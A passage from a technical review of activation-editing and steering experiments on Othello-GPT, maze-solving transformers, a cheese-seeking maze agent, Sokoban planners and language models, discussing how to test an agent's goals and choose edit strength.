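They compared three ways of editing. The first makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading toward the target board. The second follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, as Li and colleagues did. The third, the *inverse map*, uses a small network to predict the activation vector from the board, then overwrites the vector at one layer with the prediction.

They scored each edit on the squares whose legality should change. If d₀ is the distance from the network's prediction to the correct output for the original board, and d₁ is the distance to the correct output for the edited board, the score is

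(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁).

The score runs from −1, where the prediction matches the original board, to +1, where it matches the edited one. A score of 0.8 means the prediction is nine times closer to the edited board than to the original.

They also changed the rules of the game. In one variant, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own color. Other variants remove flipping, so discs keep their color once placed.

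| Rules | Edited board | Linear probe | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reachable | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Standard | Unreachable | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | Reachable | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | Unreachable | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | Unreachable | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | Unreachable | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

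Under the standard rules, whether a board was reachable made almost no difference, even when the edit flipped two discs of opposite colors. Under rules with adjacent placement and flipping, the inverse map worked on both kinds of board but noticeably better on reachable ones. So Li and colleagues' main finding holds for Othello but doesn't necessarily extend to a slightly different game.

None of the boards in the table are reachable in the variants without flipping, because the number of moves fixes how many discs of each color there are, and a single flip changes those numbers. But with adjacent placement and no flipping, the failure in the table must have come from the way the general map wrote the boards, not from their being impossible. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map only on positions after 20 moves, it scored 0.86 on the same kind of single flips, which produced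 equally impossible boards.

An edit can also fail when the edited world is possible. Brodjian and colleagues built a second environment, Rayworld, in which two discs move across a flat space and the network receives only a one-dimensional picture of them. Their edits moved one disc to a free spot, so every edited world was possible. In the basic version, the linear-probe edit scored −0.10 and the gradient edit −0.16, although the probes could read the discs' positions well. The inverse map scored 0.59. Brodjian and colleagues suspect that this network never forms a record of positions that later layers use, and instead builds the next picture gradually.

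### Mazes with extra connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of unfamiliar world in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their two transformers, Terry and Stan, read a maze as text that lists pairs of connected cells, separated by semicolons, followed by a start and a target. The network then writes out the path between them. None of the training mazes contained a loop, so each had only one route from start to target.

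Both networks collect information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. To find this information, Spies and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then used decision trees to find the features that indicated whether a particular connection was present. Terry had one such feature for each connection, while Stan combined a general semicolon feature with a feature for the specific connection.

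This code may explain why earlier attempts to edit similar networks with linear probes failed. A probe trained to detect one connection in Stan would find a direction that mixes the two parts, so adding that direction would also change the general semicolon feature. Editing only the specific feature avoids this.

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had observed in a small set of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tested 200 examples for each connection and checked whether the network's path fitted the altered maze, counting only examples that the network had solved correctly before the edit.

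Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But the comparison isn't quite even, because a connection's feature is nearly always zero except at its own semicolon. Switching it on therefore changes every position, while switching it off changes only one.

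All the removals failed in Stan, but these tests don't show whether removal itself works. The test inputs included the extra connection that the edit was supposed to delete, which made them longer than any in Stan's training. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the text and couldn't handle the additional positions, so it was already failing before the edit. The evidence that adding is easier therefore comes mostly from Terry, whose position encoding handles longer inputs better.

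Stan failed when the text listed more maze connections than it had met in training. Yet adding the extra connections by editing Stan's activations, while leaving the text at its usual length, worked in 35 percent of cases. The part of Stan that finds paths was therefore more flexible than the part that reads the text. In a goal test, a network that fails on an unusual input may still succeed when the same world is written directly into its activations. But an edit that works this rarely would make failures very hard to interpret.

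An edit can also separate hypotheses that training in these mazes couldn't. In a maze without loops, "follow the only route" and "follow the shortest route" always give the same path. If every cell is already connected to the rest, adding a connection creates a loop, so there may be two routes. When there are, "follow the only route" no longer predicts anything, but "follow the shortest route" does, unless the two are equally long. Such ties can occur on a square grid, where opposite corners of a block of four cells are two steps apart in either direction. An experimenter should leave out ties, along with added connections that don't shorten the route.

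### Why an impossible board can still work

One possible explanation is that an unreachable board consists of familiar parts, though none of these experiments tested this directly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. If the second step checks each line of discs separately, the network does not need to recognize the whole board. Flipping one disc changes only the row, the column and the two diagonals through that square. Each of those lines may be common in real games even if no game contains all of them at once.

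The structure that Lee and colleagues found in the board record fits this idea. They trained a probe with one vector for each square and one for each state (mine, yours or empty), which reads the board from combinations of the two. It reached 99 percent accuracy with fewer parameters than separate linear probes for every square and state. If the network also builds its record this way, a disc of a given color on a given square has the same code whatever the rest of the board contains, and later layers could use that code even on a board they had never received.

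Standard placement without flipping is an extreme case of unfamiliar parts. Every game under those rules fills the same checkerboard, so each square only ever takes one color. Any edit that flips a square's color therefore produces a color that never occurs there, and all three editing methods failed. The explanation predicts this failure, but Brodjian and colleagues suggest instead that there may have been no color record to edit, because a network trained on this game doesn't have to represent color separately from position.

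A less formal experiment with a different kind of network suggests that training data matters in a similar way. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli edited a small model of a scene in which an arm pushes a block. The arm's recorded position was easy to change, but every edit that moved the block moved the arm nearly as much. The author attributes this to the training data, in which the block moved only when the arm did. The evaluation used only ten frames, so the result is at best a hint.

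Othello's four central squares are never empty, so no line in training has a gap there. This allows a direct test of the explanation. An ordinary probe has no examples of an empty central square to learn from, but Lee and colleagues' probe could supply a vector for one by combining the vector for that square with the vector for "empty". An experimenter could use it to erase a central disc and check whether the model treats the moves that depended on that disc as illegal. For comparison, they would erase other discs on boards that are equally unreachable but have only familiar lines. If familiar lines are what matters, erasing central discs should cause more errors.

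Once a central square is empty, a legal move may exist there, but Othello-GPT has no token for it. The hypothesis would then predict a move the network can't make, so the experimenter would have to score only the other 60 squares. A failure could also mean that the combined vector didn't encode an empty central square well.

An experimenter could avoid both problems by training a new network on games that never contain a particular line of discs, then writing that line into the network's board record. This takes more work, but Li and colleagues have already trained a network on games that exclude one of the four possible opening moves. This removed about a quarter of the game tree, and only 0.02 percent of the network's top predictions were illegal. To check whether any failure came from the edit, the experimenter should also give the network a real game that produces the missing line. If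 the network fails on that too, it never learned what the line allows. If it succeeds on both, the familiar parts must be smaller than whole lines, perhaps single discs on single squares.

### Using a world model without having a goal

All these networks learned to predict moves or paths. When an edit changes Othello-GPT's predictions to fit a new board, it shows that the network uses its board record to work out which moves are legal, but not that the network is trying to bring about any outcome. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. A network that predicts this way favors no legal move over the others, and so favors no outcome of the game.

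Li and colleagues also trained a version of the network on championship games, whose players were presumably trying to win. To find out what each network's predictions depended on, they edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. Almost the only squares that mattered to the network trained on random games were those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered to the championship network. This is consistent with the championship network having learned something about strategy, but it could have learned to predict strong players without having any goal of winning.

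An edited board could help separate these possibilities, but only if the hypotheses make different predictions there. "Choose moves that lead to a win" is still well defined on an unreachable board, because a search program can play the game out from any arrangement, but "choose the move a champion would make" is much less well defined, since no champion has ever faced that position. The experimenter could look for boards where the winning move is one that strong players usually avoid in similar positions. The championship network would be difficult to test this way, because 5.17 percent of its top predictions were illegal even on real games.

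Spies and colleagues' mazes have the same limitation. The text names the target, and the network was trained to predict the correct path to it. A successful edit shows that the network uses its record of the maze's connections when it writes a path. But it may write paths that reach the target only because such texts usually continue that way.

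## Editing a location that is stored in several places

The networks in the previous section learned by prediction, but the maze agent learned from reward, so editing its record of the cheese's location comes closer to a real test of its goals. However, the agent stores this record in at least eleven places at a single layer. If an edit changes only some of these copies, they conflict, and an agent that walks to the old location may be acting on the unedited ones.

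### One activation out of 32,768

Mini and colleagues edited a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 that tracked its position. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

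The edit set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the spot where the agent was meant to go, and the later layers ran as usual. The agent has no memory, so the edit had to be in place at every step. The agent often walked toward the edited spot and ignored the real cheese. When the edit failed, the agent tended to go to the top-right region, where the cheese had always been during training.

Suppose the real cheese is at A and the experimenter writes +5.5 at B in channel 55. The edit adds a peak at B without removing the channel's old peak at A, and the other ten channels still peak at A. Most of the signals that reach the later layers therefore indicate A. Everything after this layer depends only on this layer's output, so the visible cheese can counteract the edit only through the activations that the edit left unchanged.

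The leftover peak in channel 55 seems to matter a little. In an earlier blog post on the same work, Mini and colleagues describe overwriting the whole channel instead of a single activation. This redirected the agent about as well but slightly weakened its attraction to the real cheese, presumably because it erased the peak at A. They also point out that if the agent had used the cheese to locate the top-right corner, conflicting peaks, on the left in channel 55 and on the right in channel 88, might have badly damaged its navigation. In practice, the edited agent usually still navigated competently, so a failure caused by conflicting copies can look like purposeful travel to the wrong place.

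A reader of the post questioned the phrase "cheese-seeking motivation", since channel 55 might only record where the cheese is. The distinction hardly matters for steering the agent, but a goal test needs the channel to record the cheese's location. If an edit changes where the agent represents the cheese and the agent goes there, that is evidence that it heads for cheese. If the edit instead overwrites the agent's destination, the agent's arrival shows only that the edit affected where it went. One way to check is to look at mazes where the unedited agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner. In those mazes, the channel should still peak at the cheese if it records the cheese's location, or at the corner if it represents the destination.

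### What writing to more copies adds

Mini and colleagues scored each edit by how likely the agent was to walk straight to the edited square. If the direct route has n steps and pᵢ is the probability of taking the i-th one correctly, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

a kind of average probability per step. In 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in all eleven channels. The difference looks small, but it compounds. On a ten-step route, an agent that takes each step correctly with probability 0.647 completes the route without a mistake 1.3 percent of the time, while at 0.695 it does so 2.6 percent of the time. Both figures are low partly because any pause or detour counts as a mistake.

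The comparison doesn't isolate the number of copies, because the edits also had different strengths, which the experimenters tuned separately. More importantly, they removed the cheese from these mazes to reduce variance. With no cheese at A, no channel had a peak there, so the ten unedited channels represented no cheese rather than cheese at A. The gap between 0.647 and 0.695 therefore measures the benefit of writing B in more channels, but not the harm from leaving A in the others, which could be larger.

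Removing the cheese also changes the agent's default behavior. Its training mazes always contained cheese, and without any it tends to head for the top right. It can therefore have a high chance of reaching squares near that route without an edit. Mini and colleagues found that the chance of reaching the edited square fell as its distance from the route grew. But at every distance, the chance was higher when they edited the seven channels they call "effective" than when they made no edit. This comparison is better evidence that the edit worked than a high chance alone, because an agent unaffected by the edit would have had the same chance with or without it.

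Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than editing one channel or all eleven. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they haven't found. That seems plausible, but real cheese also produces a natural pattern in the eleven known channels, while their edit writes a single spike in each. Copying the eleven channels from a run with real cheese on the target square, with the same walls and agent position, would separate these explanations. If the agent still does worse than with real cheese, the shortfall must come from the other 117 channels, because copying all 128 would reproduce the real run exactly. Any improvement over the spikes must come from the more natural values.

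### Copying the channels from another maze

Mini and colleagues also replaced the eleven channels with values from a different maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect behavior mostly through the cheese's location, but they also seem to carry other information, perhaps about the walls.

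The 40 percent counts any change of action, including a change to the wrong one, and misses cases where the old and new locations require the same step, so it isn't a success rate. The result is weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88 percent when it matched, so about 70 percent of the change occurred even without a change of location. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent.

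The two measures conflict less than they seem to. The cheese's location often makes no difference to the agent's action in the middle of a corridor, so averaging over every square dilutes an effect concentrated at a few forks. Mini and colleagues also suspect that they selected channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions, which would raise both figures for those channels.

When the copied values placed the cheese far from the top right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. The edit may still have worked, because the unedited agent often does the same when real cheese is there. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square and cheese outside the training region, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time overall, and less often when the cheese was farther from the corner. Even a perfect edit would therefore fail to redirect the agent in more than a quarter of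 such mazes. An edit that redirected it in 60 percent of them would have achieved 84 percent of a perfect edit's success rate.

### Vectors that work in only one direction

Adding or subtracting the *cheese vector* changes every copy of the cheese's location at the layer at once, including any in channels that nobody has labeled, because the vector covers all 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues computed it by running the agent at its starting square with and without the cheese, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted the vector at every step in 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding it did not produce a similar increase.

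At the starting square, subtracting the vector produces exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, because the vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese. At other squares the result is approximate, because the vector stays the same while the agent moves. In some mazes, but not all, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that subtracting the vector erases cheese at one location rather than reducing the agent's general interest in cheese.

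A second vector has the opposite asymmetry. In a separate post, Turner, one of the coauthors, describes altering a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this *top-right vector* drew the agent to the corner, while subtracting it had almost no effect. (The paper's formula reverses the subtraction, but its illustration agrees with the post.) Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" of going to the top right and that the vector raises it. This doesn't explain why subtracting the vector had almost no effect, since that should lower the priority.

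One possible explanation is saturation. The Mini and colleagues post suggests this for the cheese vector: if the network already has a clear record of cheese at A, strengthening that record may have no effect. Saturation could also explain why subtracting the top-right vector has no effect, because the original maze has no path to the extreme corner and so there is nothing to remove. If this explanation is right, adding the cheese vector should work in a maze without cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector should work in a maze that has the extra path. Arithmetic guarantees both results at the starting square, so only results from squares farther along would count as evidence.

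Another possibility is that the agent doesn't have the goal. This can't fully explain the cheese vector result, since subtracting the vector changes where the agent goes. But the agent's pull toward cheese depends on the situation, and in a maze where it ignores visible cheese, adding the vector may fail because the goal has no influence there. To separate this from saturation, the experimenter could choose a location where the agent goes to real cheese, remove the cheese, and add the vector for that location. If saturation is the correct explanation, the agent should go there. If it doesn't, the problem is probably the vector, since the agent's response to real cheese at the same spot rules out a missing goal.

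The third explanation is that adding the cheese vector creates an unnatural state, since it roughly doubles the cheese's usual contribution. Unnatural states can disrupt this agent. Random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector made its behavior somewhat incoherent, and Turner found that adding the top-right vector at 20 times its normal size made the agent much more likely to move down or left wherever it was. But adding the cheese vector once changed very little. If the resulting state is off-manifold, it must lie in a direction that barely affects the later layers.

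Saturation and an unnatural state can occur together. The later layers may fail to respond to a doubled signal because they never received one in training. An experimenter could vary the multiplier in small steps from −1 to +1 and plot how often the agent goes to the cheese. A curve that rises until the multiplier reaches zero and then stays flat would suggest saturation. If the agent also starts making mistakes unrelated to the cheese once the multiplier passes zero, the unnatural state is causing separate problems.

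Turner was puzzled that such crude edits worked, asking "What happened to the 'manifold of usual activations'?" Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen networks, each with the cheese in a different-sized region of the maze. Turner reports that subtracting the cheese vector worked for all the networks that ever detoured to reach cheese, although less cleanly in some.

### Edits to agents that play Sokoban

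Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have edited Sokoban-playing agents that use a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one move to the next. The network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them all three times per move. It can therefore hold copies of a fact in different layers and carry an old copy forward in time.

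These experiments edited the agent's plan, not its record of where the targets are. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) found a representation of the agent's plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) then changed such plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as an option for each.

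They built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent choose the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to one square on the long route. They repeated the "never" edits at every step. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent itself could take either route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. The table gives success rates in percent.

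| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits succeeded even though each changed only one of the three layers from which probes could read the plan about equally well. Repetition may have helped by giving the edited layer many chances to influence the others. Another difference from the channel 55 edit is that Bush and colleagues suppressed the old route as well as writing part of the new one. Random vectors of similar size also succeeded surprisingly often, though results varied greatly between vectors, so disturbing the agent is sometimes enough to divert it. The clearest result is for the box's route at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

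The edit wrote a direction on only one square of the longer route, so the agent had to fill in the rest itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, probes showed the new route in the agent's plan after four steps. In the successful cases, the agent still solved the level. This is modest evidence that its plan serves to get boxes onto targets, because it found another way to do so when the edit ruled out the first. A direct test of the agent's goal would move the target in its internal record and check whether the plan changed to match.

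Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified the channels that hold the plan in an agent of the same design. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent future movements of the agent or the boxes, and six of those represent boxes moving right. To check these labels, they tried to make the agent take a different action at 10,000 points in play. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for edits along a probe's direction. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. They think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so an edit along a probe's direction can change channels that don't hold the plan.

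The highest score, 99.7 percent, came from editing four channels that pass the next action to the output. Such an edit is reliable because little computation remains after it, but for the same reason it provides almost no evidence about the agent's goal. The experimenter has nearly chosen the action directly, without testing whether the agent would choose it after a change in its record of the world.

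Conflicting records in this network can also compete. When short-term channels represent different directions for a box on the same square, they suppress each other through the weights between them, and only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this in a level with two equally good routes. One route soon disappeared from the plan, but both stayed active when they removed the connections between the two directions. In a network like this, an edit that is slightly too weak may have no lasting effect, and a stronger one may prevail even if it conflicts with most of the network's records.

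Two channels can hold different directions without conflicting. The agent may plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. It then holds "right" in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one, which isn't part of the competition. After the first push, "down" moves into the short-term channel. An experimenter who assumed the two channels were copies and wrote the same direction in both would erase a good plan. The maze agent may have a similar complication. According to the Mini and colleagues post, editing channel 88 had about the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

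Taufeeque and colleagues also found a way to erase many copies without pushing the network far from its usual states. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the latest picture and the other channels. This removes what the channel has stored over time but leaves it with a plausible value. Doing this to all 59 plan channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels cut the share by 41.3 percent. The untouched plan channels therefore made up for only part of the loss.

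Moving a target in this agent's internal record would be harder than moving the cheese. Eight channels mainly represent where objects are, especially the targets, but all three layers also receive information from the picture each time they run. If the experimenter wrote a new target location only once, the layers would still receive the old one from the picture nine times per move. The experimenter would have to repeat the edit each time or change the picture too.

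### Changing every copy together

An experimenter should first run the unedited agent with the real cheese at A and then at B, and keep only the mazes in which it goes to the cheese both times. Otherwise an agent that ignores distant cheese will fail the test however good the edit is. The first step toward B should also differ from the first steps toward A and the corner.

To find the copies, the experimenter can run the same maze with the cheese at A and at B and record which activations differ. In the maze agent, copying all 128 channels from the B run into the A run is guaranteed to work, but it is no more informative than moving the real cheese. The experimenter can then copy fewer and fewer channels for as long as the agent still behaves as it does with real cheese at B. The last set that works is enough to carry the location, even though the other channels still encode A. This is safer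 than picking channels by eye, but it may need repeating in several mazes because different channels may matter in different places.

The edit should then remove A and write B in all of these channels at once. One way is to use the agent's activations at the starting square. If s(A) and s(B) are those activations with the cheese at A and at B, and h is the current state, the edited state is

h − s(A) + s(B).

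This gives exactly the state for real cheese at B when the agent is at the starting square, but only approximates it at other squares, as with the cheese vector. At those squares, copying the state from a real run with the agent at the same square is more accurate. In a network with memory, the experimenter must also edit every layer that holds a copy and repeat the edit whenever the network could restore the old value.

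Next, the experimenter should run the test both with the cheese visible at A and with it removed from the image, so that it no longer conflicts with the edit. If the agent goes to B only when the cheese is removed, the edit probably missed some copies, and the failure with the cheese present isn't evidence against the goal. If the agent goes to B only when the cheese is visible, it may be failing in the other version because it never trained on a maze without cheese. The result is strongest if the agent goes to B in both versions.

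Finally, probes at later layers should all read B as the cheese's location. These probes need training on mazes with cheese in many places, because the agent's own training mazes have cheese only in the top-right region. If the probes all still read A, the edit failed, and the agent's behavior is not evidence about its goal. If some read A and others B, the copies still conflict.

The maze agent also allows a check close to its output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions, such as channel 121 for "up" and channel 73 for "right". Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40 to 52 percent, so these channels influence behavior. But they don't reliably show where the cheese is. In one set of decision squares where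 the cheese was outside its training region and channel 73 was strongly active, the agent went right about 98 percent of the time, although the cheese was to the right in only about a third of cases.

The direction channels show where the agent is about to go. If the location probes read B but the direction channels point toward the corner, the new location has reached the later layers without determining the agent's choice. In a maze where the agent goes to B when the cheese is really there, it may be acting on a copy of the location that no probe has found. The edited state may also differ from a natural one in a way the probes can't detect. Detecting that difference requires a measure that accounts for how the copies normally vary together.

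## Choosing the strength of an edit

An edit that changes every copy of a fact can still be too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the network keeps acting on the old fact, and if it is much too strong, the network stops acting sensibly. In both cases the agent doesn't go to B. Experimenters therefore try a range of strengths and plot a *dose-response curve*, which shows how behavior changes with strength.

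Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a usable middle range of edit strengths in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. The vector for each word was the model's activations on a request to talk about that word, minus the average for other words. At low strengths, the model typically answered that it detected nothing. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the word in about 20 percent of trials. At higher strengths, its answers were mostly about the injected word or did not address the question, and as the strength increased further they became garbled.

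### Why the effect levels off or reverses

The range of strengths at which an edit appears to have no effect depends partly on what the experimenter measures. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, the log-odds of B start at −4, and each unit of strength adds 2. The probability of B is then 2 percent without an edit, 12 percent at strength 1, 50 percent at strength 2, 88 percent at strength 3 and 98 percent at strength 4. An agent that always takes the likelier option shows no change before strength 2, although the log-odds rise steadily. Recording probabilities as well as choices makes weak effects visible. Past strength 4, the probability levels off because it can't exceed 100 percent.

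With more than two options, the intended one can become less likely again. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified language model and a steering vector made from a difference of averages. In their model, an edit of strength α changes the probability p(z) of each output z to

p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(y)e^(αM(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. M(z) is the average log-probability of z on examples of the target concept minus its average on the other examples. An output gains probability as long as its M is above the current average of M over all outputs. As α grows, probability moves to outputs with a high M, so this average rises and eventually overtakes all but the highest. Most outputs therefore rise to a peak and then fall.

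Suppose B lies up and to the right of an agent, and the first step toward it is up. M is 1 for "up", 2 for "right" and 0 for the other moves. Before the edit, "up" has a probability of 20 percent, "right" has 2 percent and the other moves together have 78 percent. The probability of "up" rises to 37 percent at strength 1 and 44 percent at strength 2, then drops to 31 percent at strength 3 and 15 percent at strength 4. At strength 4, "right" has 84 percent, so the agent would fail the test even though nothing inside it had broken.

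The simplified model has no layers after the edit and fits its training data perfectly. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven real language models, which they steered toward 12 concepts such as joy and lying. In most cases, the share of answers that showed the concept followed an S-shaped curve. Some exceptions occurred at strengths where punctuation became the most likely next token.

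Real transformers also have normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size before the next computation. In the toy maze, dividing each edited vector by its length turns (0, 1, 1), from strength 1, into (0, 0.71, 0.71), and (−9, 10, 1), from strength 10, into (−0.67, 0.74, 0.07). The edit doesn't change the third activation, which represents the open corridor, but after normalization that activation is only a tenth as large at strength 10 as at strength 1. The agent might then walk into walls because one large signal has made the others too small to have much effect.

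Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the experimenter steers every position in the text, the output stops depending on the prompt in the limit of large α. Later blocks receive only normalized vectors, so what they add stays bounded while the edit grows with α. After the final normalization, only the direction of the steering vector remains. A maze agent built and steered this way would choose the same move in every maze. At 20 times its normal size, Turner's top-right vector had a similar effect on the real maze agent, though that agent isn't a transformer and the cause may differ.

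Units that cross a threshold for the first time are harder to notice, because the output can still look right. The hand-built ReLU network from Grant and colleagues shows how this depends on strength. If the experimenter adds their steering vector at strength α instead of 1, the inputs to the three units for the class-B state in case 1 are

- unit 1: 0.25α − 0.5
- unit 2: 0.5α − 0.5
- unit 3: 1.5α − 1

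Unit 3, the hidden one, switches on at α = 2/3 and changes the decision to class A by itself. Unit 2 switches on at 1 and unit 1 at 2, but unit 3 still supplies 80 percent of the score at strength 2 and always more than two thirds. No strength changes this decision through units 1 and 2 alone. In case 2, unit 1 changes the decision at any positive strength, and unit 3 stays off up to 4/3. A strength of 0.5 avoids the hidden unit in both cases but changes the decision only in case 2.

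### The validity-decay formula

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to describe the whole curve with one formula. They pair two answers to the same question, one showing the target trait and the other its opposite. *Preference* is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. *Utility* is the log-odds that the model gives either answer, which they use as a proxy for general competence.

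Their account rests on two main assumptions. The first is that when a model handles an input reliably, its activations lie on or near a low-dimensional region, which corresponds roughly to the natural states. The second is that later layers decode a state less reliably the farther it is from this region, that stronger edits move states farther away on average, and that this accounts for most of the lost competence. They express the remaining reliability, or validity, as

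D(α) = (1 + (α − c)²/L)^(−p).

Here c is the strength at which the straight line of edited states meets the natural region, while L and p control how quickly validity declines on either side. Each takes separate values for positive and negative strengths. Preference and utility are then

- preference = (kα + β)D(α) + b
- utility = β′D(α) + b′

where k measures how directly the vector pushes toward the trait, and β, b, β′ and b′ are constants. Utility has no kα term because they assume that the vector barely pushes on utility directly. With c = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. If k = 1 and β = b = 0, preference is 0.8, 1 and 0.8 at those strengths. The push toward the trait keeps growing, but past strength 2 the loss of validity outweighs it.

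Xu and colleagues tested the formula on one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. Preference rose almost linearly for small edits, then flattened, while utility usually peaked near zero. For steering vectors, the fitted curves had an average R² of 0.96 to 0.98 for preference and 0.98 to 0.99 for utility, where 1 is a perfect fit.

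These high values are weaker evidence than they seem, because a preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters. In a harder test, curves fitted to one set of questions were applied unchanged to another. The average R² for vectors was 0.78 to 0.99 for utility but only 0.53 to 0.88 for preference. In one case R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the average everywhere, and for edits to the weights it fell as low as −12.03. The formula describes the shape of a curve well, but an experimenter can't rely on it to predict the right strength for new cases.

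Xu and colleagues infer validity from the same output curves it is meant to explain, without measuring how far the edited states are from natural ones. Saturation and normalization could bend these curves in similar ways. The formula also doesn't easily explain why the curves flatten at high strengths. For large α, the first term of preference is proportional to α^(1−2p), so it settles at a nonzero value only if p is exactly one half. Normalization produces a plateau without requiring any particular parameter value.

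A better test would estimate D from the utility curve and use it to predict the preference curve, since both curves come from the same edited states. Xu and colleagues instead use a separate D for each curve. Their utility measure is also narrow, because it falls whenever the model shifts to a third answer, even a good one.

In some settings, a small edit in either direction slightly increased utility. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that any small edit does harm, because in their model the average prediction loss on training data grows in proportion to the square of the edit strength, α², when α is near zero. They confirmed this on a million tokens of ordinary web text. The two findings may be compatible, since the loss was measured on general text, while utility depends on the probability of two particular answers. If the α² rule holds, doubling a small strength doubles the change in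 log-odds but quadruples the added loss, so there is good reason to prefer the weakest edit that works.

### How often steering fails

Even at a good strength, a steering vector can push many cases the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests vectors trained on 250 examples and evaluated on 500 for each combination of dataset and prompt type. Every prompt type increased the average preference for the target answer, but 29 to 43 percent of samples moved in the opposite direction. On the six least steerable datasets, about half did.

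*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports more favorable results across 12 tasks and six models. It uses *function vectors*, which are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Average accuracy rose by 25 to 41 percentage points, and it fell below the unsteered level in at most 1 percent of cases. These figures are for the best layer and strength, and the paper acknowledges that an average can rise while many individual examples get worse.

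The choice of model matters too. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Performance varied greatly between models, and across the methods many models didn't improve or got worse. A poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain most of the failures with function vectors, because the study tried every layer and multipliers from 0.5 to 64. It also tested DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers instead of editing activations. On a test of truthful answers, DoLa improved two of ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse, even though the study reported each model's best setting on that same score.

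An agent that heads for rewards could therefore fail a goal test in a third or more of the mazes because of the vector. The experimenter should report the average shift and the number of mazes in which the result shifted in each direction.

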